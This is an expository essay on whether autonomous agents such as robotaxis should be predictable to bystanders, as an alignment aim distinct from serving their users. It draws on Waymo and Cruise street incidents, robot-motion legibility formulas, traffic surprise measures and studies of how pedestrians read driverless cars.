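# Predictability to Bystanders as an Alignment Target Distinct from Serving the User

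## How does being predictable to bystanders differ from serving the user?

An AI agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, with limited human supervision. Some agents drive cars, use websites on a person's behalf, negotiate or trade. Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want, focuses on whether an agent serves the person who uses it or the company that built it. But agents also affect bystanders, people who never asked for their services but who drive, cycle, sell and publish around them and have to guess what they will do next. An agent is predictable to bystanders when it does what an observer who knows its goal would expect. An agent can be predictable in this sense without serving its user, and the reverse is also possible.

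Suppose a passenger who is late for a train takes a robotaxi, a taxi driven by software. There is a free space at the kerb outside the station, but pulling into it takes 20 seconds longer than stopping in the traffic lane. The driver behind expects the taxi to pull in.

The case is an ordinary one. When the company Cruise still ran robotaxis in San Francisco, the city's transport agency, the SFMTA, complained to the state regulator that Cruise's cars were "stopping exclusively in the travel lane even when curb space is available", which was less than people expect of human drivers. In comments on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the SFMTA warned that dropping passengers off more than 18 inches from the kerb creates hazards for them and for other road users, so stopping in the lane can also endanger the passenger in a hurry. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous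 vehicles* ends by calling for studies of everyday conflicts like this one, including those involving a passenger with a connection to catch, because the usual life-and-death dilemmas exaggerate what these cars will face.

The passenger is the user, the person whose goals the agent serves in a task. The driver behind is a bystander, meaning anyone affected by the agent's action who is neither its user nor its developer. A bystander who deals directly with the agent, such as a seller or a negotiator, is a counterparty. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes similar roles. A developer makes the model, a deployer builds and runs the larger system around it, a user starts that system with a goal, and third parties encounter it as it runs. In that paper, "user-alignment" means a system's tendency to follow the goals its user specifies.

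User-alignment is one possible alignment target, meaning something developers might design or train a system to achieve or respect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several others that often go by the same name: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Readers can easily take nearly all of these to be the passenger's. "Hurry" is an instruction, catching the train is an intention, and a history of tipping for fast rides reveals a preference. On that reading, the driver behind is left out unless somebody decides to include them.

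"Expects" is also ambiguous. The driver may have an empirical expectation, which is a forecast that the taxi will pull in, or a normative expectation, which is a belief that it ought to and that others may hold it to this. The distinction comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In the strict version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do, as distinct from one's own view of what is right. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Waymo researchers, uses the looser sense and applies it to roads. Drivers forecast that some other drivers will speed or be drunk (30% of drivers killed in the United States in 2022 were over the 0.08% alcohol limit), but hardly anyone thinks they ought to. With infants' car seats, the forecast and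 the "ought" almost coincide, since 98.8% of children under one ride in them.

In the robotaxi case, assume the driver behind believes both that the taxi won't stop in the lane and that it shouldn't. On a street where every taxi double-parks, the driver would predict the stop and still resent it. Predictability, as defined above, concerns what the driver predicts.

### Neither aim implies the other

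| | Predictable to bystanders | Surprising to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| **Serves the user** | A shopping agent compares prices on retail websites, picks the item its user wanted and checks out as a human customer would. | The robotaxi stops in the traffic lane and the passenger catches the train. |
| **Fails the user** | The robotaxi queues for the kerb like every other taxi and the passenger misses the train. | A robotaxi edges towards a gap in a police traffic block, hesitates, and drops back into the queue. |

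The case in the bottom-right cell has happened. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco to clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that a driverless Waymo tried to get around the stopped cars until officers closed the gap. A passenger would have gained nothing from this. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes another example, in which a woman sat behind two Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes before she called the police. A car that stays parked at a green light is no use to a passenger, and no driver behind it would expect it to do that.

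In a case that is harder to classify, Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. This plainly fails the user, but to the airline it looks like an ordinary sale. The sale matches the airline's expectations only because the airline has guessed the wrong goal, and an observer who knew about the cheesecake would be astonished. Conduct can therefore match what a counterparty expects without being predictable in the sense used here. Predictability depends heavily on how much an onlooker knows about the goal, so any measure of it has to specify that knowledge.

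### Safety, legality, courtesy and honesty

Predictability tends to accompany several other good qualities, and people often confuse them. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) sorts reasons for a car's conduct into categories. It puts "behave like a predictable 'good driver'" under regulatory compliance, courteous driving under social legitimacy, and driving that passengers find comfortable under user and public acceptance. Separating courtesy from comfort seems right, but putting predictability under compliance seems wrong, because people correctly predict a good deal of illegal behaviour.

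Gazetteer SF's *Waymo’s double parking problem is our double parking problem* points out that San Francisco's human drivers block lanes all the time, so a robotaxi that double-parks breaks the law but surprises nobody who lives there. A car that keeps strictly to the speed limit where everyone else exceeds it is lawful but somewhat unexpected. Lawmakers can also write what a robotaxi ought to do into the rules. Portland's 2026 requirements, for example, forbid robotaxis to pick up or drop off passengers in a vehicle or bicycle lane (BikePortland, 2026). A robotaxi there could not block a lane for the late passenger's 20 seconds, regardless of what the driver behind expected.

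Waymo's parking record in San Francisco shows that conduct can be predictable and still harm bystanders. The company's cars there received 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Rides also surged over this period, so the increase is not evidence that the cars park worse than before. Electrek (2026) found that one address near Fisherman's Wharf drew 577 of the tickets and another address drew 369, so anybody who works on those blocks can predict with some confidence that a Waymo will stop where it should not. The violations include obstructing traffic and blocking bike lanes. Hoodline (2026) describes footage of cyclists and scooter riders weaving around a Waymo stopped in their lane. It also reports a lawsuit by a cyclist who says that a Waymo pulled into a bike lane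 and a passenger's door opened into her path, throwing her into a second robotaxi. A cyclist who knows where Waymos tend to stop can at least slow down, but the lane is still blocked.

Safe driving can also be unpredictable to bystanders. Hard braking startles the driver behind, but Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that it is also a common way to avoid a collision, so an insurer who penalises every hard brake may discourage the right response. A good crash record is also little evidence of how a car behaves at the kerb. The Next Web notes that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile across four cities in an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, but that a robotaxi can drive safely and still block a fire lane.

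Suppose the robotaxi has the right of way on a clear road and stops to let a waiting driver out of a side street. The stop is kind to the waiting driver, but it surprises the driver behind, who had every reason to expect the taxi to keep going and now has to brake. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues rank safety above courtesy. In their view, driving can be good even if it is discourteous, but not if it is unsafe.

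Being predictable also differs from being honest. If the taxi switches on its hazard lights at the moment it halts in the lane, the signal is truthful but arrives too late for anyone to plan around. A haggling agent that opens every negotiation with an invented rival offer is dishonest but predictable, since sellers who have dealt with it before will expect the claim and discount it.

### Why satisfied users are not enough

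Making users happy does not guarantee that a system will be predictable to bystanders, because the feedback used to train it comes from users. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that in preference-based fine-tuning, developers collect people's judgements about which responses they prefer, and over time the model learns to favour what those people consistently endorse. Suppose a developer tuned a robotaxi this way on passengers' ratings. If stopping in the lane earned slightly better ratings than stopping at the kerb, the tuning would produce more lane stops, without any instruction or rating from the driver behind.

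Only part of the driver's loss comes from unpredictability. If the taxi stands in the lane for 40 seconds, the driver loses much of that time whether or not the stop was foreseeable. A surprise stop also makes the driver brake late and miss the chance to change lanes fifty metres back. It adds some risk as well, since traffic conflicts typically begin with behaviour that surprises other road users, according to Fraade-Blanar and colleagues. The passenger's 20 seconds don't account for any of these effects on the driver.

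*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes the general problem. A system can perform almost perfectly and transparently and still be misaligned, because it optimises for one group's goals at the expense of another's. The paper's example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected are the least able to correct the model. Blocked drivers are far better off, but they too have few ways to correct anything. Nobody is at the wheel to wave at or ask to move, as The Next Web observes, and enforcement comes after the fact. Developers do get complaints in the form of parking fines, and Waymo says it is learning from its cars' mistakes, but a fine for an illegal stop doesn't show whether the stop surprised anyone.

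One decent reply in defense of user satisfaction is that surprise wears off. If robotaxis always stopped in the lane, other drivers would come to expect it, so pleasing users can lead to predictability through repetition. But bystanders would be caught out by some stops while they learned the pattern, and they may have good reason to object to the behavior they learn to expect.

The other reply is that users are bystanders too. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues stress that the same person is a passenger, a pedestrian and a cyclist within a single week, so a passenger who thought about it would want taxis to behave as others expect. I think this shows that users share an interest in a general policy of predictability, and that their ideal preferences, the ones they would have on reflection, partly support it. The argument is weaker for the ride in progress, because this passenger gives up the 20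 seconds today and somebody else benefits. It is weaker still on the web, where many people who send agents to shop will never run a shop.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea appeared first in engineering. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin wrote in 2016 that automated vehicles should fit into the flow of traffic "without disrupting other road users", a phrase Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote in their survey of what good driving means. A World Economic Forum article (2019) on principles for self-driving cars included the requirement that a car's behaviour be predictable to other drivers, and mentioned following traffic rules in the same sentence. In 2021, De Freitas and colleagues proposed that automated vehicles should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable (SPRUCE). Their list separates predictability from safety and from comfort, which is mostly the passenger's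 concern. But a list of qualities does not settle what to do when two of them conflict, and at the station the passenger's convenience conflicts with what the other driver expects.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. Direct alignment is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, while social alignment also covers its effects on everyone else, including externalities, or harms to outsiders. Surprise is one such harm among many, so predictable behavior can still harm bystanders. For example, a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane would delay other drivers even if they all expected it to stop.

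*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) and later Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, turned this into a relation among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Gabriel and Keeling argue that telling a system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when several parties are involved. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, summarises the account as examining each pair of parties in turn and finding distinct ways for alignment to fail. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists favouring the user at society's expense as one such failure, which fairly describes the lane stop. It also lists favouring society at the user's expense, and a taxi that always made its passenger late to avoid even slightly surprising other drivers would arguably qualify.

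"Society" is too broad a term for a single driver on the road, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* itself acknowledges that society is not a monolith. The driver behind a taxi has already chosen a speed and following distance based on where they expect that taxi to stop, and is not making a general claim about the direction of AI.

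## How is predictability to an onlooker defined and measured?

The driver behind the robotaxi has a forecast of where it will stop. Measuring predictability means quantifying that forecast and comparing it with what the taxi does. Roboticists developed a way to do this for robot arms reaching across a table, and Waymo researchers later developed another for traffic. Both methods need an observer model, the probability distribution over the agent's actions that researchers attribute to an onlooker.

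### Guessing a goal from a path

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. The term "legible" comes from handwriting. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) point out in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* that people write their diaries in a quick, habitual hand but take more care when someone else has to read the page.

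Both guesses rest on the expectation that an agent will reach its goal efficiently, which psychologists call the principle of rational action. The model represents efficiency with a cost, such as the length of the path. Observers consider higher-cost paths possible but exponentially less likely, so P(path) is proportional to exp(−cost).

Bayes' rule then turns this into a guess about the goal. Suppose the robot has travelled part of the way. For each candidate goal, the observer considers all the paths from the start to that goal and asks how much of their total probability belongs to paths that begin with the movement just seen. That share equals

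exp(−cost so far) × (sum of exp(−cost) over all ways to finish) ÷ (sum of exp(−cost) over all ways to make the whole trip)

These sums are hard to compute, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each one by its cheapest path. Multiplying by the prior, which is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, gives

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(least cost from start to goal − cost so far − least cost from here to goal)

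The exponent is zero if the robot has wasted no movement on its way to that goal, and negative if it has taken a detour, which makes the goal less probable.

The predictability score of a finished path is exp(−cost of the path), so the cheapest path to the known goal scores highest. The legibility score averages the probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part:

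Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

T is the duration of the movement. In a ten-second reach, the moment at one second counts nine times as much as the moment at nine seconds.

### Why the two scores pull apart

In this example, cost is path length in metres. Two goals, A and B, are each 10 m from the robot and about 4 m from each other, and the observer initially thinks they are equally likely. The robot is going to A. It can head straight there or exaggerate by curving away from B.

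| | Straight path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled so far | 4 m | 4.2 m |
| Left to A | 6 m | 6.2 m |
| Left to B | 6.5 m | 7.45 m |
| Exponent for A | 10 − 4 − 6 = 0 | 10 − 4.2 − 6.2 = −0.4 |
| Exponent for B | 10 − 4 − 6.5 = −0.5 | 10 − 4.2 − 7.45 = −1.65 |
| P(A) | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.61) = 0.62 | 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.19) = 0.78 |
| Likelihood of the finished path, relative to the straight one | 1 | exp(−0.4) = 0.67 |

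The exaggerated path is more legible because it makes the robot's goal clearer at this point, but it is less predictable because an observer who already knew the goal would find the finished path 0.67 times as likely as the straight one.

The cost so far appears in the exponents for both goals, so it cancels out when the observer compares them. The comparison here depends only on how much further away B is than A, which is 0.5 m on the straight path and 1.25 m on the exaggerated one, so wasted movement does not in itself lower the legibility score. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that with another common cost, squared speed added up over the movement, a planner that maximises legibility alone can bend the path without limit. The modelled observer can choose only between A and B, whereas a real person would at some point decide that the robot was broken or was going somewhere else.

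### What people made of the robots

Dragan and her colleagues tested the formulas on 432 people recruited online. Each person watched slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Each character had a direct path and an exaggerated path. Some participants knew the target, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others did not know the target and stopped the video when they thought they could identify it.

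On average, people rated the direct paths 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. The exaggerated paths scored higher on a combined measure of how early and how correctly people guessed the goal, at 6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would score 2.5. So matching expectations and revealing the goal were distinct properties in practice as well as in theory. But both effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation.

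HERB was an exception, because people didn't find its direct path any more predictable than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five people without a technical background how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and all five gave different answers. One thought HERB's hand was too big and would knock over the other object. Another thought it would move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grab the bottle from above. The researchers' assumption that people expect a short, smooth reach was wrong for this robot.

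Dragan and Srinivasa also tested how far a robot should exaggerate its movement. They set different limits on how far a dot's path could depart from the expected one, and collected 297 usable responses to videos of the results. Legibility rose as they raised the limit to 40 units, then levelled off. They had expected it to fall at 320, but it didn't, apparently because most people had made up their minds in the first moments. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the whole first half of the movement before guessing where the dot was heading. They were more confident and accurate at 40 than at 320, and at 320 they were more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

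These participants watched videos and had nothing at stake. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion also improved performance, trust and comfort when people worked alongside a physical robot. But those people shared a task with the robot, which makes them closer to users than to bystanders.

### Later tests

Other researchers have proposed many rival formulas for legibility. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten of them, from six papers, with people's guesses. They filmed a robot arm making eight different movements towards one of three objects, and 640 people guessed the target after seeing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of one movement. The rank correlation between a formula's score and the share of people who guessed correctly was typically around 0.5 in size.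 The negative correlations came from formulas that subtract points for long paths, since people guess better the more of a path they have seen.

In a second test, 102 people watched a simulated arm from one of three angles. Dragan's score correlated negatively with their guesses, because it was higher for the straighter movement, which people did not find more legible. The test used only two movements, so it is weak evidence against the formula. More importantly, people's accuracy depended on their viewing angle, which is not part of Dragan's score. A cyclist beside a robotaxi and a driver behind it see the same manoeuvre from different angles, so it may be clear to one and not the other.

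Most of these experiments also used tidy scenes with a few objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach for one of five objects in a row, or one of 20 in a cluttered arrangement. They stopped the arm partway and asked people to rank their guesses about its target. With both planners tested, guesses landed significantly further from the true target in the cluttered scene. Some of that drop would have happened however the arm moved, because the chance of a random guess being right fell from one in five to one in 20. The comparison between planners is more informative, because they did equally well in the tidy scene but the researchers' own planner, which steers away from non-target objects, did significantly better in the clutter. Results from tidy scenes may therefore be a poor guide to predictability in busy places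 such as a kerbside.

The study that comes closest to the situation of a bystander put people in the robot's way. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long. In it, 45 people walked back and forth to place stickers while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot:

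- One made its destination clear.
- One signalled which side it would pass on and stuck to that side.
- Two signalled a side but adapted it to the way the person was walking.
- One only avoided collisions.

People rated the robot that signalled its destination least competent, at 4.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.05 for the robot that only avoided collisions and 5.66 and 5.75 for the two adaptive robots. They also changed speed most abruptly around it.

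This result is awkward for the simple definition of predictability. Goyal and colleagues note that legible and predictable motion coincide when an efficient path to one goal would make no sense for any other goal, and a corridor is such a case. The robot that signalled its destination was thus both predictable and legible about where it was going. But people in a hallway already know that the robot is going to the other end, and they need to forecast whether it will pass on the left or the right. A claim that an agent is predictable therefore has to specify what people can predict about it.

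The experiment doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the adaptive robots also got out of the way. Participants complained that the destination-signalling robot "ignored my location", which concerns courtesy as much as clarity. They rated all five versions similarly on how quickly they could tell where the robot was going.

Pedestrians may also be looking at their phones. Goyal and colleagues model this by dividing the cost in the formula by a number, λ, that represents inattention. In the example with goals A and B, setting λ to 2 lowers P(A) from 0.62 to 0.56 on the straight path and from 0.78 to 0.65 on the exaggerated one. In a second study with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this.

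People also form expectations from a robot's record. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put shapes into matching holes, and to step in when it was about to fail. Legible motion had no significant effect on how well people told successes from failures, but with only ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The robot's competence did matter. People failed to correct 11% of the coming mistakes when the robot usually failed, and 3% when it usually succeeded. They also needlessly interrupted 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded when the robot was competent, and 2% when it was incompetent. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and react to any sign of a slip. If so, the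 same movement can worry an onlooker more when it comes from a robot with a better record.

### Explicability

In task planning, a robot or program chooses a sequence of actions, such as fetching, opening and carrying, rather than a path through space. A plan is explicable to the extent that it matches a plan the observer would expect, given what the observer believes about the agent's abilities and task. One way to measure this is to count the actions that differ between the agent's plan and the closest plan the observer would expect.

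A delivery robot that can't open fire doors might take a longer route. This is the best plan available to it, but it baffles an office worker who believes the robot can open doors. The robot could make its plan explicable by telling the worker that it can't open fire doors, which would change the worker's expectation without changing the route.

Explicable plans aren't always predictable. If a robot can reach an office by two corridors of equal length, either route will make sense to an onlooker who knows where it is going, but the onlooker can't tell which one it will take. This difference matters to anyone who has to keep out of the robot's way.

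### Measuring surprise in real traffic

On the road, nobody can list two candidate goals and write down a cost function for each. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström of Waymo (2023) instead learned the observer's expectations from data. They used a neural network trained on real traffic to forecast where each road user would be over the next few seconds. The forecast is a probability distribution over positions, which covers both the route a vehicle might take and how far along it the vehicle might be. The researchers then used four measures to compare forecasts like these with what happened.

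| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | The event with the probability that the observer gave it | Even the likeliest event gets a positive score, and the score depends on how finely one divides up the road |
| Residual Information | The probability of the event with the probability of the likeliest event | An observer with no idea what will happen gets a score near zero whatever happens |
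| Bayesian surprise | The forecast for a future moment before and after new evidence | It rises even when the evidence only settles an open question |
| Antithesis | The same two forecasts, but only for outcomes that were unlikely and have become likelier | It stays at zero when the observer was torn between two outcomes and one of them happens |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer gave to what then happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An action that the observer forecast at 2% carries 5.6 bits of surprisal, and one forecast at 60% carries 0.7 bits. The second score is above zero even if 60% was the highest probability the observer gave to any action, in which case the observer has no reason to be surprised. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues cite experiments in which people reported no surprise when the most expected event occurred. Surprisal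 also requires discrete events, so researchers divide the road into bins. Halving the size of the bins roughly halves each probability and adds about one bit to every score, although nothing on the road has changed.

Residual Information solves both problems. It divides the probability of the most likely event by the probability of the event that happened, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. The 60% action now scores zero and the 2% action scores 4.9 bits, and the size of the bins no longer matters because it affects both probabilities equally. This measure also connects the traffic research to the robot arms, because if probability falls exponentially with cost, a path's Residual Information is its extra cost over the lowest-cost path. The exaggerated path to A, which is 0.4 m longer than necessary, scores about 0.6 bits.

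The other two measures, Bayesian surprise and antithesis, track changes in the onlooker's forecast. Suppose a car on a motorway has its indicator on, and the driver behind gives it a 49% chance of changing lanes, a 49% chance of staying in its lane because its driver forgot to switch the indicator off, and a 2% chance of braking hard. When the car starts to move over, the forecast shifts to 98% for a lane change and 1% for each alternative. Bayesian surprise, which measures the distance between the old and new forecasts, is 0.9 bits. Antithesis is zero because a lane change was well within expectations. If the car had started to brake hard instead, raising the probability of braking from 2% to 90%, both measures would have been between 4.6 and 5 bits.

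Measures that compare forecasts can detect sudden braking earlier, because braking changes where a car will be in two seconds well before it has much effect on where the car is now.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two events recorded by Waymo's vehicles, in which one road user's sudden move forced another to react. In one event a car cut in front of a neighbouring vehicle, and in the other a car stopped abruptly in the middle of a right turn. As intended, Antithesis stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise did. But two events only illustrate the method. The researchers chose them because they looked surprising, and did not compare the scores with any driver's own account. The measures also don't separate relevant surprises from irrelevant ones, so a car that stops unexpectedly on a parallel road may score highly even if it affects no one on the observer's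 road.

A bigger problem for bystanders is that a surprise score can be low either because the driver behind the robotaxi correctly forecast what it would do or because the driver had no firm forecast. If the driver thinks the taxi is equally likely to pull in or stop in the lane, Residual Information and Antithesis are both zero when it stops in the lane. The driver is not astonished, but couldn't plan for the stop either. Surprisal is one bit here even though the driver isn't astonished, which makes it a poor measure of felt surprise but a better measure of whether people can plan around an agent.

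In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) define predictability as the average log-probability per step that people would give to a robot's movement, given its goal and the situation. This average can hide rare and extreme behaviour, which they say evaluators should report separately because one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials.

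### Waymo's reference driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates how a careful and competent human would respond to a conflict in traffic, and Waymo uses it as a benchmark for how well its own software can avoid crashes. Waymo describes the central idea as minimising surprise, but ReD does not measure how much a robotaxi surprises other people.

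ReD appears to be based on the model described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025). The simulated driver predicts what another vehicle will do, initially assuming that it will follow norms such as staying in its lane. At each moment, the model calculates how badly the driver's current plan is turning out, a quantity called surprise, and adds it up over time. Once the total passes a threshold, the driver drops the plan and looks for a better one, such as braking or swerving. Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a car ahead that brakes suddenly and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car fails to give way at an intersection.

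In this model, the simulated driver trying to avoid a crash is the one who is surprised. When Waymo compares its software with ReD, it learns whether the software copes with other people's unexpected behaviour as well as a careful human would, but not whether the software's own behaviour was unexpected. In the published tests, the other vehicle doesn't react to the simulated driver, so nobody else in the scene can be surprised.

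A researcher could also use the model in reverse, by placing the simulated human in a car behind a robotaxi and recording how much surprise builds up when the robotaxi brakes suddenly. Waymo says that ReD could be extended to interactions between road users, so this may be done. The result would need careful interpretation, because active inference, the theory behind the model, closely ties what a driver expects to what the driver prefers. The simulated driver is modelled as preferring to keep a certain speed, stay in lane and avoid harsh braking, and surprise is recorded when the plan falls short of this. A driver who knows that a taxi always blocks the lane outside the station could therefore still register some surprise, simply because being held up is unwelcome.

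### Whose expectations?

Every score in this section depends on the choice of observer model. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) note in *SLOT-V* that researchers often build these models by hand from intuition, and propose learning them from people's guesses about what a robot is doing. However, their tests trained the system to imitate existing handmade scores, so they show that such learning is feasible but not that the learned models match people better. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest asking people to demonstrate the movement they would expect, or recording when they step in to correct a robot. They warn that the estimates may depend on whom researchers sample, in what setting and how.

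This is a serious limitation for an agent that meets the public. The participants in the first hallway study came from a university, were 22 years old on average and rated themselves as fairly familiar with robots. A score based on their expectations may not hold for an 80-year-old who has never seen a robot. Expectations also change with experience. Dragan and Srinivasa mention early results in which people got better at predicting a robot's motion after seeing more of it, though they improved much less when the motion was unnatural.

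Whether the observer knows the goal matters just as much. Predictability is defined for an observer who does, but Waymo's forecasting network has to work from what is visible on the road. Suppose that one robotaxi passenger in ten is in a hurry, and that the taxi stops in the lane 40% of the time with a hurried passenger and 2% of the time otherwise. An observer who knows that the passenger is in a hurry gives the stop a probability of 40%, or 1.3 bits of surprisal. The driver behind doesn't know and has to average over both cases, which gives about 6%, or 4.1 bits. A developer will therefore get a better score by testing the taxi against the informed observer, even though the driver behind is the one who has to brake.

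## What happens on the street when machines do the unexpected?

A driver who sees a robotaxi slow down has a second or two to work out why. The taxi may be giving way, preparing to turn, looking for a space at the kerb or reacting to something the driver can't see. Human drivers routinely judge each other's intentions and mostly get them right, because a car's movements reveal a good deal about what its driver means to do.

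### How road users settle who goes first

Traffic rules don't settle everything. At a four-way stop in the United States, the first car to arrive goes first, but two cars often arrive at nearly the same moment. One driver then rolls forward half a metre, the other stays put, and the first drives on. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) quotes an older description of driving as "the presentation of action, a request for reaction". The half-metre roll fits that description well because it shows what the first driver means to do and gives the other a moment to object.

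Other movements work in a similar way, though most have more than one possible explanation.

| Movement | What others usually take it to mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing before a pedestrian | The driver is giving way | The car is about to turn |
| Staying still at a junction | The other car may go first | The driver is distracted, or the software is undecided |
| Creeping forward | The car is about to go | It needs a better view round a parked van |
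| Leaving a long gap ahead | There is room to merge | The car simply keeps a long following distance |
| Drifting towards the kerb | The car is about to stop | It is making room for a cyclist |

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction who has studied self-driving cars for years, explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) that road users combine signals to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences.

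Timing changes how other drivers interpret a car's movement. If a car hesitates for half a second when its turn comes, nobody thinks anything of it. If it hesitates for three seconds, the other drivers will probably conclude that it is letting them through, and one of them will go. If the car then starts moving, it surprises them, even though it had the right of way all along.

Slowing is especially hard to interpret at corners. A vehicle that slows on a straight road is probably yielding to the pedestrian ahead, but a turning vehicle has to slow down anyway. In a dissertation on how pedestrians and cyclists experience turning automated vehicles, Harkin notes that most evidence on slowing as a signal comes from simpler manoeuvres. A car that passes every test on a straight road might therefore still confuse people at a junction.

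### The family at the kerb

Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied how automated vehicles handle these exchanges in *The Halting Problem*, which won a best paper award at a leading human–computer interaction conference in 2023. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts trying out the cars. They found that the cars had particular trouble with yielding, both in deciding when to give way and in detecting when someone was giving way to them.

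The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the clips. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street, hoping to cross where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, and the car starts to move. They jump back onto the pavement, and the person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

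The parents' inferences were all sensible. When the car slowed, they could not tell whether it was yielding, so they offered it the right of way. When it stopped anyway, they thought it had refused their offer, and the long wait strengthened that impression. After 11 seconds, they might have put the chance of the car moving off just then at 5%, which would give its start a surprisal of 4.3 bits. If it had moved after one second, when they might have thought it equally likely to go or stay, the surprisal would have been one bit.

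The car drove on, as the parents had asked, but only after they had given up on the request. The delay didn't help the passenger either, who sat still for 11 seconds and then had to apologise to strangers for the car. Better timing would have served both the user and the bystanders, whose interests did not conflict here.

The footage can't show how often such things happen, because enthusiasts choose what to film and have little reason to upload a clip of a car crossing a junction without incident. The researchers chose to examine sequences closely rather than count them, which is a good way to find out how an encounter goes wrong. The videos also mix two kinds of system, since they showed both Waymo and Tesla cars, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*. Tesla's system at the time was driver assistance that a human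 had to supervise, so when a Tesla hesitated, the person at the wheel had also chosen not to press the accelerator.

### What has changed since 2023

Brown has since filmed automated vehicles in the United States himself, and still sees the same trouble at four-way stops. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, published in March 2026, he describes cars that drive up to the junction, stop, and wait a very long time before moving. Sometimes a car then sets off at the same moment as another and stops again, which leaves the other driver even less sure what it will do.

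His colleague Hannah Pelikan rode self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and filmed the people they met. She found that a sudden stop, even if it is technically the safest choice, frustrates and confuses people who are in a hurry. In her words, human interaction has no "time-out mode". A program can treat stopping as a pause while it computes its next action, but the people around it will respond to the stop as an action in itself.

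Waymo has also made its cars more assertive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes two police officers remarking on how human the cars' driving had become, just before a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. More assertive cars should hesitate less at junctions, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 video analysis with the newer software to check.

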